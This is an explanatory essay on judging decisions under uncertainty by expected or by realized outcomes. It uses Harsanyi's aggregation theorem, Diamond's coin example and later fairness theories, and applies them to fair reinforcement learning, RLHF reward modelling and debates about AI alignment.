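# Should AI objectives be judged on expected outcomes or on realized outcomes?

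## What it means to judge by expected or by realized outcomes

*Ex ante* and *ex post* evaluation are two ways of judging a decision that affects several people and whose result is uncertain. An ex ante judgment is based on what each person can expect before anyone knows the result. An ex post judgment is based on how people would fare, relative to one another, in each possible result. Welfare economists and philosophers have argued over the choice since the 1950s, because the two judgments can rank the same options in opposite orders. Designers of AI systems that act under uncertainty on behalf of many people now face it too, because they have to decide whether a system's objective averages over possible results before or after comparing how people fare.

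Suppose a decision-maker can benefit two people, Ann and Bob, and has a fair coin. In *Assessing risky social situations* (2009), the economist Marc Fleurbaey discusses four ways to distribute the benefit, which this report calls Give to Ann, Coin, Split and Shared gamble. The numbers measure how well off each person ends up.

| Prospect | If heads (Ann, Bob) | If tails (Ann, Bob) | Ann's expected utility | Bob's expected utility | Total |
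|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give to Ann | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Coin | 4, 0 | 0, 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Split | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Shared gamble | 4, 4 | 0, 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Each expected utility is an average over the two ways the coin can land, so Bob's under Coin is half of 0 plus half of 4. The last column is the same for all four options, so a sum of utilities cannot rank them. Someone who cares only about the total must be indifferent among them, and few people are. Give to Ann gives Bob no chance of getting anything. Coin gives him a chance, but it is certain to leave one of them with nothing. Shared gamble always leaves them equally well off, though it may leave both with nothing.

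### Outcomes, prospects and utilities

An *outcome* is a complete description of how things turn out for everyone affected, with no uncertainty left. A *state of the world* is a way things might be that the decision-maker neither knows nor controls, such as how a coin lands. Johanna Thoma introduces these ideas with the choice between living on a boat and staying in one's home town. The state is whether the boat is seaworthy. Depending on the state, the outcome of living aboard is life on a boat with or without storm damage, while the outcome of staying is life as usual in either case.

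A *prospect*, or *lottery*, is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Economists sometimes distinguish the two. In *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, Mongin and Pivato use "lottery" when the problem gives the probabilities, as in roulette, and "prospect" when it gives only the possible states and people must supply their own probabilities, as in betting on a horse race. The distinction doesn't matter for a fair coin.

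To compare prospects by their average outcomes, we need numbers that measure how much better one outcome is than another, not only which is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with two prospects. The first is an even chance between outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and the second is an even chance between outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. But if the numbers show only the order of the outcomes, we could replace the 5 with 10, and the second prospect would then have the higher average, 5 against 3.

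In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern found a way to measure the gaps between ranked outcomes, using choices between lotteries. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is offered a ticket that leads to either Cardiff or Amsterdam. If a three-quarters chance of Cardiff makes the ticket exactly as good as a certain trip to Bangkok, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on the traveller's scale. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 0.75, which is also the ticket's *expected utility*, the sum of each prize's utility times its probability. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would get 4. The zero and the unit can be chosen freely, but the traveller's preferences fix the relative spacing. A scale of this kind is called a *von Neumann–Morgenstern utility*.

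This construction doesn't establish how one person's scale compares with another's. Two travellers might give the same answer to every question even if one loves Cardiff and the other only dislikes it less than the alternatives. Adding Ann's 4 to Bob's 0, or calling the pair unequal, therefore assumes that the numbers are comparable between people. Fleurbaey makes this assumption explicitly, and most of the literature on fairness under risk needs some version of it.

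### Where the average goes

A *welfare function* is a rule that combines the utilities of everyone affected into one number. The utilitarian rule adds them up. Other rules also respond to how utility is distributed. *Prioritarianism*, for instance, counts a benefit for more when it goes to someone badly off. Under certainty, a planner only has to apply the rule. Under uncertainty, the planner must also average over possible states, and Adler and Treich (2016), in *Consumption, Risk and Prioritarianism*, define two approaches by whether this averaging comes before or after combining utilities across people. The ex ante planner works out each person's expected utility and applies the welfare function to those expectations. The ex post planner applies the function to the utilities people would have in each state, then takes the expected value of the results. If W is the welfare function, E is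 the average over states, and u and v are Ann's and Bob's utilities, the ex ante planner maximizes W(E[u], E[v]) and the ex post planner maximizes E[W(u, v)].

For a plain sum, it makes no difference whether we average or add first, so a utilitarian doesn't have to choose between the two formulas. For a rule that is sensitive to inequality, the two formulas generally give different results, and the dispute is about that difference.

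The ex post formula also contains an average. An ex post judge doesn't have to wait for the outcome or know it in advance, although the name suggests this. In Coin, anyone can work out before the toss that one person will have 4 and the other 0. As Fleurbaey remarks of this case, learning how the coin lands would add only the names of the winner and the loser, which an impartial judge doesn't need. In Shared gamble, the judge doesn't know whether both people will have 4 or both will have 0, and so gives each possibility a weight of one half.

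The term "ex post" is not used uniformly. In the study of voting and fair division, "ex post fairness" often means that a property must hold in every result the lottery could produce, which is much stricter than requiring a good average. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026), on siting a shared facility, clearly distinguishes two objectives. The ex ante objective is the largest of the individuals' expected costs, and the ex post objective is the expected value of the largest cost anyone actually bears. The ex post value may be low even if some realizations are quite unfair.

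### Pareto, dominance and independence

Much of the argument turns on three principles, each of which looks innocent by itself.

*Ex ante Pareto* holds that a prospect with higher expected utility for everyone is better. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, illustrate it with a decision by the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force in 2009 on whether to recommend routine mammograms for women aged 40 to 49. The Task Force judged that for each woman the expected harms of testing slightly outweighed the expected benefits, and it recommended against. It did so although screening would have considerably helped the women who had cancer without knowing it. If every woman's expectation is better without screening, the principle leaves nothing more to discuss. (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think that in certain cases there is more to discuss.)

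*Statewise dominance* holds that if one prospect has a better outcome than another in every possible state of the world, it is the better prospect. Someone who would rather have life as usual than life on a boat, whether or not the boat has storm damage, should stay at home and doesn't need to have the hull inspected first. Fleurbaey defends the principle by imagining an adviser who shares our ranking of outcomes and knows which state is the true one. We would follow that adviser, and when one option is better in every state, we already know what the advice would be. "Better" here refers to the outcome as a whole, as the person judging ranks it. It does not require that every individual be better off in each state, and in hard cases who loses varies from state to state.

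*Independence* is the axiom that mixing two prospects with the same third prospect, at the same probability, does not change their ranking. A traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok should also prefer an even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam to an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam, because the Amsterdam half is common to both. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived expected utility from this and other axioms, and independence is the one people most famously break. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version of Maurice Allais's 1953 example in which someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets. The safe option pays $2,400 whatever the ticket. The risky option pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the safe option. If tickets 35 to 100 instead pay nothing in both options, many of the same people switch to the risky one, although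 only a part common to both options has changed. Whether they are being irrational is still disputed.

In 1955 John Harsanyi proved that if ex ante Pareto and the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, including independence, all hold, then social welfare is a weighted sum of individual utilities. Anyone who objects to the last column of the table therefore has to reject at least one of these assumptions.

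### How an AI system comes to have an objective

Reinforcement learning uses trial and feedback to train a *policy*, which is an AI system's rule for choosing actions. The system's surroundings are partly random, and the policy itself may be too, so choosing a policy means choosing a lottery over outcomes. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an example that matches Coin except for the size of the prize. A policy serves two users. Half the time the first user gets a return of 1 and the second gets 0, and the other half of the time the returns are swapped.

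A *reward function* scores what happens, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected score. Reward thus plays the role that utility plays in decision theory. With one user, this is enough to define the objective. With several, the designer must also choose a welfare function and decide whether to average over outcomes before or after applying it. The 2022 paper maximizes expected welfare, which applies fairness within each episode, so that a policy that is unfair in every episode doesn't count as fair. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) maximizes the welfare of expected returns, which applies fairness to averages across episodes, on the ground that maximizing expected welfare cannot guarantee fair treatment.

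Nobody can write down a reward function for most of what people want from a language model, so developers learn one from human judgments. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, as a system in three parts. First, people compare two responses to the same prompt. Second, developers fit a *reward model*, a function that scores responses, so that it tends to give the preferred response the higher score. Third, they optimize the policy against those scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with.

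The usual way to fit the scores is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. If the scores are equal, the rater is equally likely to choose either response, and the larger the gap, the more likely the rater is to choose the higher-scored one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that comparisons can therefore identify relative rewards but no absolute level, so the zero is as arbitrary here as it was for the traveller. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that when raters disagree, pooling their comparisons produces a single score that is not a neutral "human preference", because it already embodies some rule for weighing one rater against another, whether or not anybody chose that rule deliberately.

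### Three questions that are easy to run together

The claim that an AI system "should be judged by its results" may be an answer to any of three questions, and answering one does not settle the other two.

Fairness could apply to people's chances or to what they end up with. Coin and Split illustrate the difference because Ann and Bob have the same expected utility under both, but only Coin is sure to leave them unequal. A person can hold either view before the toss, using the same probabilities, and in this sense "ex ante" and "ex post" name rival theories of fairness.

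Whether to judge a decision by what the decision-maker could foresee or by what happened is a separate question. Suppose someone picks Shared gamble and the coin comes up tails, so Ann and Bob both get nothing. People may disagree about whether this was a bad decision or a reasonable one with bad luck without disagreeing about fairness, because Shared gamble treats Ann and Bob alike however the coin lands.

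The same issue comes up in training. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Hindsight*, object that training on outcomes fails to separate what happened from whether the system could have anticipated it, so a lucky success earns the same reinforcement as a confident one. *Future-as-Label* (2026), by contrast, rewards forecasts by how events turned out, and treats it as an advantage that the grader has information the forecaster could not have had.

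Some methods fall between judging by expected outcomes and judging by realized ones. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes that evaluators rate a chatbot's advice after seeing a simulated consequence of following it. The evaluators judge with hindsight, but they see only what a model predicts would happen, and over many simulations the training target is still an expectation.

The last question is whether the raters who supply the data compare outcomes or lotteries. An engineer could ask a rater to compare "Ann 4, Bob 0" with "Ann 2, Bob 2", or to compare Coin with Split. A ranking of outcomes gives only their order, whereas choices between lotteries fix the spacing, as with the three cities. A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to finished responses instead gets its spacing from how often raters prefer one response to the other. The format also limits which opinions raters can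 express. A rater who thinks Bob deserves a chance can say so by choosing Coin over Give to Ann, but not when the only choice is between "Ann 4, Bob 0" and "Ann 0, Bob 4".

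## Harsanyi's theorem and Diamond's objection

Harsanyi's theorem has three premises, which Greaves states for a fixed population in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. The first is that each individual's ranking of lotteries, from better to worse for that individual, obeys the axioms of expected utility theory. The second is that the overall ranking, which orders the same lotteries by how good they are for everyone taken together, also obeys those axioms. The third, unanimity, is that a lottery at least as good as another for every individual is at least as good overall, and is better overall if it is also better for someone. Unanimity is a stronger form of ex ante Pareto because it also requires that two lotteries be equally good overall when they are equally good for every individual.

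None of these premises mentions addition, and yet together they make the overall ranking a weighted sum of individual utilities.

### Why the utilities add up

The table of four options shows where the addition comes from. Suppose the social value is zero when Ann and Bob both get nothing, A when only Ann benefits, B when only Bob benefits, and C when both do. Society obeys expected utility theory, so Coin is worth (A + B)/2 and Shared gamble is worth C/2. Ann and Bob each expect 2 from either prospect, so both are indifferent between them. Society must therefore be indifferent too, which means C = A + B. Society cannot add anything for equality when both people have 4, or subtract anything for inequality when only one of them does.

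The same reasoning works for any prospects. Because the individuals' indifference settles society's, a prospect's social value can depend only on Ann's expected utility, a, and Bob's, b. Call that value W(a, b). Now mix two prospects, with probability p of the first and 1 − p of the second. Ann's expected utility from the mixture is the average of her expected utilities from the two prospects, weighted by p and 1 − p. The same goes for Bob, and for society. So the value of W at a weighted average of two points always equals the same weighted average of its values at those points. A function with this property has no curvature, and must take the form

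W(a, b) = αa + βb + k

where α, β and k are fixed numbers. The strict part of the unanimity premise makes α and β positive. Harsanyi's original proof was incomplete, as Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, note, but rigorous ones now exist.

The proof assumes that if everyone is indifferent between two prospects, society is too. A reader might accept only the strict principle that what is better for everyone is better overall. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows that the strict principle is nearly enough. Suppose everyone is indifferent between X and Y, and everyone prefers some other prospect G to another, B. If we mix a small chance of G into X and an equal chance of B into Y, everyone prefers the first mixture, so society does too, however small the chance. If society's ranking has no sudden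 jumps, it therefore cannot rank Y above X. Swapping G and B shows that it cannot rank X above Y either.

The premises imply equal weights only if we also judge "Ann 4, Bob 0" and "Ann 0, Bob 4" to be equally good. All four options in the table then have the same social value.

### Bob's chance

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to the premise that society obeys expected utility theory. As Epstein and Segal retell the case, a government with one indivisible good and two identical citizens has to choose between Give to Ann and Coin. If the government is impartial and satisfies Harsanyi's premises, it must be indifferent between them, but many people are not. In *Fairness and risk attitudes*, Bradley and Stefánsson (2023) describe the same choice for someone who has one kidney to allocate between two patients with equal need, equal expected benefit and equal time on the waiting list.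 It is equally good for either patient to get the kidney, yet drawing lots seems better than simply picking one.

An impartial judge who prefers Coin to Give to Ann violates the independence axiom. Suppose "Ann wins" is the outcome "Ann 4, Bob 0" and "Bob wins" is its mirror image. The judge ranks these outcomes equally. Coin is an even mixture of "Bob wins" and "Ann wins", and Give to Ann can be treated as an even mixture of "Ann wins" with itself. The two mixtures differ only in that Coin has "Bob wins" in one half where Give to Ann has "Ann wins". Because the judge is indifferent between those two outcomes, independence requires indifference between Coin and Give to Ann.

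Comparing the options state by state gives the same result. If the coin lands heads, both options end in "Ann wins". If it lands tails, Give to Ann ends in "Ann wins" and Coin ends in "Bob wins", which is equally good. Bradley and Stefánsson use a version of statewise dominance that covers such ties, which implies that Coin cannot be better. The strict version is hardly easier to satisfy. If Ann received 4.1 instead of 4 under Give to Ann, that option would have the better outcome whichever way the coin landed, so anyone who still preferred Coin would violate the strict version too.

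Preferring Coin doesn't violate ex ante Pareto, because Ann's expected utility is higher under Give to Ann and Bob's is higher under Coin. Someone who prefers Coin can therefore keep ex ante Pareto and deny only that society's ranking obeys independence. Epstein and Segal replace independence with a preference for randomizing, and derive a welfare function that includes squares and products of individual utilities, whereas Harsanyi's is a sum.

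### Harsanyi's reply

Harsanyi would apply expected utility theory to society too. In *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics*, Harsanyi (1978) called its postulates "absolutely inescapable" criteria of rationality for policy decisions. Applying them here has intuitive appeal, because exactly one person gets the good under either policy, and the government could have given it to the same person without the toss.

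In 1975 Harsanyi also attacked the intuition behind the coin, doubting that lotteries promote fairness at all. Even if they did, Harsanyi argued, an official lottery would be superfluous, because accidents of birth and life history have already randomized who gets what. Harsanyi asked why a bureaucrat's draw should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". One example was a genetic engineering programme that reshuffles genes among people at random, which hardly anyone would think better than leaving the natural distribution alone.

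Epstein and Segal answer that their axiom favours a draw only when society is currently indifferent between the options. If two people had equal chances in a natural lottery and one has won, their claims may no longer be equal, and a second draw could make things worse. (Whether a society that tosses once must keep tossing is a separate problem about consistency over time.) I think this answer weakens the genetic example, but it also makes the value of tossing a coin depend on how far back one starts counting chances, and Epstein and Segal say that their model does not fix the starting point.

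Some reasons for drawing lots are compatible with Harsanyi's theorem. After a shipwreck in 1841, a seaman named Holmes helped to put passengers out of an overloaded longboat without drawing lots. The judge at his trial held that lots would have been the fairest way to choose, and added that no other method guards so well against "partiality and oppression". A utilitarian can accept this second reason, because if officials tend to choose their friends, requiring them to draw lots leads to better results. Diamond's case is harder because lots bring no such benefit. The government is impartial, and the good goes to one of two people with equal claims whether or not it draws lots.

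In 1975, Harsanyi also advised anyone who finds the sum of utilities insufficiently egalitarian to give up the unanimity premise and keep the axioms of rationality. Giving up unanimity allows someone who objects to Coin's unequal result to prefer Split, even though Ann and Bob are each indifferent between the two. But it doesn't help someone who prefers Coin to Give to Ann, because indifference between those options was derived from impartiality and independence, without unanimity.

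### Describing the outcome more fully

The philosopher John Broome suggested a way to keep both the coin and the axioms. If it matters how Bob came to have nothing, then "Bob lost after a fair draw" and "Bob was passed over" are different outcomes and should be listed separately, just as we already distinguish getting a good honestly from getting it by fraud. Coin and Give to Ann then no longer lead to the same outcome when the coin lands heads, so independence no longer requires us to be indifferent between them. This also works with a plain sum of utilities. Suppose being passed over lowers Bob's utility by 1. Give to Ann then yields 4 for Ann and −1 for Bob, a total of 3, while Coin still yields 4.

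The obvious objection is that any choice that seems to violate independence will satisfy it if we may split outcomes wherever we like. People who switch in Allais's example could say that "nothing, when I could have had $2,400 for certain" differs from plain "nothing". An axiom that every pattern of choice satisfies rules nothing out, so it cannot support a theorem about what society must prefer. A defender of the axiom therefore needs an independent account of which differences should make two outcomes count as distinct. Fairness is a better candidate than most, since people recognize unfair treatment as grounds for complaint even when no lottery is involved. But that is a moral judgment, and we have to make it before we apply the axiom.

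The theorem also requires a ranking of all lotteries over the listed outcomes, including one that yields "Bob lost after a fair draw" with certainty. Nobody could offer such a lottery, because a draw that Bob is certain to lose is not fair. Bradley and Stefánsson think Broome's reply is partly right, but they leave open whether one can always redescribe the outcomes without contradiction.

Finally, the unfairness has to be bad for someone. If being passed over is bad for Bob, it should count in Bob's utility, and the theorem still applies. If it is bad without being bad for anyone, perhaps because Bob never learns of it and is no worse off, then two prospects can be equally good for every individual and yet differ in overall value, which violates the unanimity premise.

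So redescription preserves the axiom as a constraint on people who have already said what they care about, but not Harsanyi's argument against the coin. A defender of Coin can now accept every premise, agree that society should maximize a sum, and include fair treatment in that sum.

### Which theories leave room for the coin

Bradley and Stefánsson take Diamond's judgment as given and ask what else one must believe to hold it. They keep ex ante Pareto, drop statewise dominance for society, and let both individuals and society depart from expected utility theory.

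Their main result compares two quantities. Suppose $100 can go to Ann outright, or to Ann or Bob by a fair lottery. Let c be the sure amount that is exactly as good for a person as an even chance of $100, and suppose it is the same for Ann and Bob. Let e be the amount that, if given to each of them, would be exactly as good socially as giving Ann the whole $100. This is an *equally distributed equivalent*, measured here in dollars. By ex ante Pareto, the lottery is as good as giving c to each. Giving Ann the money is as good as giving e to each. The lottery is therefore better exactly when c is larger than e, that is, when society is more averse to inequality than individuals are to risk.

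If Ann and Bob are neutral about risk, c is $50, and any aversion to inequality lowers e below $50 and favours the lottery. But suppose they dislike risk enough that c is $40, while society doesn't mind inequality, so e is $50. Then society should prefer to give Ann the money. On this view, concern for what people can expect may be a reason not to toss a coin, because the toss exposes both of them to a risk they dislike.

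The result means that no theory can allow the coin if it first values each outcome without regard to its chance and then combines those values in any way. *Rank-dependent utility*, the best-known rival to expected utility as a theory of rational choice, is also hard to reconcile with the coin. It starts from the worst possible result and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of its probability. In the form defended by the philosopher Lara Buchak, that function gives chances short of certainty less than their full weight. If it squares the probability, an even chance of a kidney counts as a quarter of a kidney. Two patients' chances then add up to half a kidney, which is less than the whole kidney one patient would get without a draw, so a planner who maximizes the total will simply pick a patient. A planner with a strong enough aversion to inequality would still draw lots,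 but Bradley and Stefánsson think it *ad hoc* to assume that this aversion is always strong enough. Applying rank-dependent utility to society as a whole doesn't allow the coin either, because the theory implies statewise dominance.

They favour their own theory, *chance-sensitive utility*, in which a chance of a good is itself a good with diminishing returns, so raising a patient's chance of a kidney from 0 to 50% is worth more than raising it from 50% to 100%. If an even chance is worth 0.6 of a kidney to each of the two patients, the lottery has a total value of 1.2, while picking a patient has a value of 1. The planner can therefore prefer the lottery by adding up these values, without a separate preference for equality. This is close to Broome's idea, since it counts chances as part of what people have, but they also explain what to add to the description and why.

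The evidence for diminishing returns is that the same assumption explains people's well-known preference for known over unknown probabilities. This evidence is indirect when applied to a fair coin, whose probabilities everyone knows. The assumption also implies that a patient should prefer an even chance of the kidney to a certain benefit half as good, and a cautious patient may disagree. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that a chance can be good for people whether or not they want it. They also accept the awkward consequence that, if chances have more steeply diminishing returns for bold Ann than for anxious Bob, a planner who maximizes the total should give Ann the better chance in the lottery.

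### What the sum is a sum of

Another objection is that even if Harsanyi's premises and proof are correct, his conclusion may not deserve the name "utilitarianism". The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark pointed out that the theorem adds up von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, whereas utilitarians wanted to add up well-being. The two measures agree on which outcomes are better for a person, but the theorem doesn't show that they agree on how much better.

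The difference between utility and well-being matters for equality. Suppose that Ann and Bob each have well-being equal to the square of their von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, so utilities of 1, 2 and 3 correspond to well-being of 1, 4 and 9. Adding up their utilities then means adding up the square roots of their well-being, so the same ranking of prospects is utilitarian on the utility scale and prioritarian on the well-being scale.

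Sen insisted that when we talk about welfare, "there is no obligation to talk about V-values only" (V-values are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities). Harsanyi replied that using these utilities in every decision while refusing to call them welfare was a "cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves argues that the two were not disagreeing about anything substantial. Whether a cubic package "twice as big" as another needs a doorway twice as wide depends on whether "twice as big" refers to the side, the face or the volume. Greaves suggests that "well-being" was similarly ambiguous before decision theory, because usage settled which lives were better but not the exact ratios between differences in well-being. Harsanyi stipulated a scale and then proved a theorem about it.

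Well-being could be measured on other scales. If it is happiness, one could count the distinguishable steps between two states of mind, or use the concentration of some hormone. Greaves tentatively concludes that the lottery scale fits ordinary talk better, because it comes from judgments about how much a change matters, and there's no reason to expect a hormone's concentration to match those judgments. But if Harsanyi may stipulate one scale, a prioritarian may stipulate another, and neither refutes the other by doing so. Greaves also concedes that the theorem yields only *weighted* utilitarianism, since each person's scale has its own unit.

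However we label the quantities, the overall ranking is still based on their sum, so Coin is still no better than Give to Ann, even though Coin gives Bob a chance.

### The theorem in AI research

Writers on AI have used the theorem to justify adding up people's utilities. The LessWrong post applies it to coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that a powerful AI should do what humanity would want on reflection. It concludes that the AI's utility function should be a weighted sum of people's utility functions, and defends this by saying that the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are widely agreed to be necessary for any rational agent. Diamond disputed that premise for an agent that acts on behalf of many people, so the appeal to general agreement does not settle the matter.

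Kinney (2025), in *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms*, applies the theorem to the evaluation of prediction algorithms, such as those that predict reoffending. Someone evaluating such an algorithm may care about several measures of accuracy and several of fairness. Kinney imagines one agent for each measure, who cares only about that measure, and requires that the overall evaluation rank two lotteries over scores equally whenever all the agents are indifferent between them. It follows that the overall score is a weighted sum of the agents' utilities. The theorem does not determine the weights, which Kinney leaves to moral and political debate.

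Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve object that what matters is how people fare once the uncertainty is gone. Kinney replies that this objection loses its force here because the imaginary agents are not people and cannot be wronged. That seems right about the agents, but the measures often describe real people. One of Kinney's examples compares how often an algorithm wrongly gives members of two groups the negative classification, and a lottery that might turn out very badly on that measure might turn out very badly for one of the groups. Kinney also assumes from the start that the overall evaluation ranks lotteries by expected value, so Diamond's question does not come up.

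Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make the broadest criticism in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They describe the theorem as the usual technical argument for aligning AI with the aggregate preferences of humanity, and they dispute several of its premises. They argue that rational agents need not obey expected utility theory, and that people often cannot rank two options, in which case no utility function represents their preferences. Comparing utilities between people also needs a moral justification that decision theory doesn't provide. The theorem further assumes that everyone shares the same probabilities. Harsanyi's result fails once people may use their own probabilities, and Mongin and Pivato describe this failure as essentially the same problem as the clash between ex ante and ex post criteria.

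Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that common practice does not match the theorem. When developers pool comparisons from many raters to train a language model, the result is equivalent to a Borda count, a voting rule that awards points by rank and ignores how much each person stands to gain or lose. The raters also often aren't reporting their own welfare. They may be judging whether a response is harmful, and if most of them fail to notice a certain kind of abuse, weighting raters equally will not protect its victims.

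The paper's other criticisms do not challenge the theorem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that no computer could maximize humanity's aggregate preferences efficiently, and that no developer has the incentive to build a system that tries. Both claims could be true even if the weighted sum were the correct standard, and the paper itself distinguishes a standard of rightness from a procedure for making decisions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems instead follow norms that suit their particular roles and that the people affected would negotiate and could each reasonably accept.

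## Fairness in people's chances

A planner who shares Diamond's preference for the coin can build it into a welfare function that responds to inequality in what people can expect. An *ex ante prioritarian* works out each person's expected utility, applies a strictly concave function to each expectation, and adds up the results. A strictly concave function rises less and less steeply, so improving someone's prospects counts for more when those prospects are poor. If f is the function, and E[u] and E[v] are Ann's and Bob's expected utilities, the value of a prospect is

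f(E[u]) + f(E[v])

If f is the square root, Give to Ann scores √4 + √0 = 2. Ann and Bob each expect 2 under Coin, Split and Shared gamble, so each of these options scores √2 + √2, or about 2.83.

*Ex ante egalitarianism* also favours equal expectations, but it may count a gap between two people's expectations as bad in itself, so its formula need not have a separate term for each person. An extreme version is based only on the worst prospects anyone has, as is the ex ante objective in *Ex-ante versus Ex-post*.

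Both views rank Coin, Split and Shared gamble equally, because they depend only on people's expectations, which are the same in all three cases. A more sharply curved f makes Give to Ann look worse but leaves the other three tied. A curved f therefore accounts for the complaint that Bob never had a chance, but it does not account for the complaint that Coin is sure to leave somebody with nothing.

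### A welfare function that favours the coin

Epstein and Segal derive their quadratic welfare function from two conditions on society's ranking. *Randomization preference* says that if society is indifferent between two prospects, but some people prefer one and some prefer the other, a fair coin toss between them is better than either. *Mixture symmetry* says that if society is indifferent between two prospects, a two-thirds chance of one and a one-third chance of the other is as good as the reverse, and likewise for any other pair of probabilities. Society has already judged the competing claims equally strong, so favouring one mixture over the reverse would show a bias.

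They add that individuals obey expected utility theory, that society's ranking has no sudden jumps, and that society respects unanimity. Welfare must then be a quadratic function of people's expected utilities, or rank prospects exactly as one does. To see how the quadratic form fits, call the prospects X and Y, and compare a mixture that gives X probability p with the mixture that gives Y probability p. For a quadratic W, the difference in value works out to

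(2p − 1)(W(X) − W(Y))

because the terms that multiply utilities from X by utilities from Y are the same in both mixtures and cancel. If X and Y are equally good, the difference is zero, as mixture symmetry requires.

The square-root rule fails this test. It scores both "Ann 4, Bob 0" and "Ann 1, Bob 1" at 2. But a two-thirds chance of the first and a one-third chance of the second scores 2.31, while swapping the two chances gives 2.23.

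For two people whom society treats alike, with non-negative expected utilities a and b, Epstein and Segal's example becomes

A(a² + b²) + 2ab

where A is at least 0 and less than 1. With A at one half, Give to Ann scores 8 and the other three prospects score 12. The same formula can be rewritten as the square of the average expectation minus a penalty for how widely expectations vary between people. As A approaches 1, the penalty disappears and the ranking becomes utilitarian. This reading requires a common zero and unit for everyone's utility.

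How much the theorem adds to Diamond's intuition depends on mixture symmetry. Epstein and Segal acknowledge that many other functions express a concern for fair chances. Someone who likes the square-root rule can keep it by denying that balanced claims must stay balanced in every pair of mirror-image mixtures.

### Sharing out chances of survival

A more modest defence does not assume a particular welfare function. In *In Defence of Pigou–Dalton for Chances*, Stefánsson (2023) imagines that Ahmed has a one-half chance of surviving the next year and Bogart, who is alike in every other morally relevant way, has a two-thirds chance. We can raise the chance of only one of them, by ten percentage points. The expected number of deaths is the same whomever we help, but Stefánsson thinks we should help Ahmed. We could justify this to Bogart by saying that Ahmed's need is greater, but if we helped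 Bogart, we would have no comparable justification to give Ahmed.

Under the general principle, a given increase in the chance of survival does more good when it goes to the person with the lower chance, provided it does not raise their chance above the other person's. This applies only when the two people would have equally good lives if they survived and their deaths would affect others in the same way. The principle adapts the Pigou–Dalton principle, which applies the same idea to transfers of well-being. The legal scholar Matthew Adler defends Pigou–Dalton by arguing that worse-off people have stronger claims, and Stefánsson argues that the same reasoning applies to people with worse chances. The principle about chances supports holding a lottery for a single kidney. With a further assumption about adding up small benefits, it also supports rescuing a known victim over preventing the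 same expected number of deaths among many people.

Favouring the lottery conflicts with statewise dominance, and Stefánsson offers a separate reason for giving dominance up. Ann enjoys taking risks with her own well-being and Bell dislikes it. They face these two prospects, with equally likely states:

| Prospect | State 1 (Ann, Bell) | State 2 (Ann, Bell) |
|---|---|---|
| Ann takes the risk | 30, 50 | 70, 50 |
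| Bell takes the risk | 50, 30 | 50, 70 |

Both women prefer that Ann take the risk. In each state, the two outcomes differ only in which woman gets which result, so an impartial planner must rank them equally. Dominance then requires the planner to be indifferent between the prospects. Stefánsson compares this to not caring who gets chocolate ice cream and who gets vanilla when each person prefers a different flavour and both could have their favourite.

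This is a good reason to doubt that dominance holds without exception, but it doesn't yet justify tossing a coin in Diamond's case. The exception for Ann and Bell rests on respecting a unanimous preference, whereas in Diamond's case Ann would rather have the good outright. Stefánsson replies that once we allow one exception, it is hard to see why unequal chances shouldn't justify another. A defender of dominance can answer that each exception needs its own argument. The unanimous-preference example doesn't support the standard ex ante formula either, because each woman's expected well-being is 50 under both prospects, so that formula also ranks the prospects equally.

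The numbers in the table cannot be von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, since someone who maximizes expected utility is risk-neutral on that scale. Stefánsson instead derives a scale from comparisons of exchanges. If someone holding an orange and a Mercedes would rather swap the Mercedes for a Volvo than the orange for an apple, the difference in value between the cars is larger than the difference between the fruits. Enough consistent comparisons determine the relative sizes of the differences between outcomes, and none of them involves risk. Stefánsson regards the choice between the two scales as a modelling decision, so the argument will not persuade someone who has settled on the von Neumann–Morgenstern scale.

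### A change that is worse in every result

Fleurbaey objects to the ex ante view with an example about climate change. In one scenario the far north and south gain while the tropics suffer, and in the other the reverse happens. Either way, the resulting distribution of well-being is much worse than it would have been without climate change. But if everybody might either gain or lose, people's expected utilities may be no lower than before, in which case the change is harmless on the ex ante view.

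Replacing Split with Coin is a small version of the same change, and the conflict is clearer if the winner gets slightly more. Suppose each of two regions has 2 now, and the change would let a coin decide which region gets 4.2 and which gets 0. Each region then expects 2.1, so the change scores 2.90 under the square-root rule, against 2.83 for no change. But either actual result scores only 2.05 under the same rule. The planner therefore favors the change while knowing that they will judge the result to be worse, whichever region wins.

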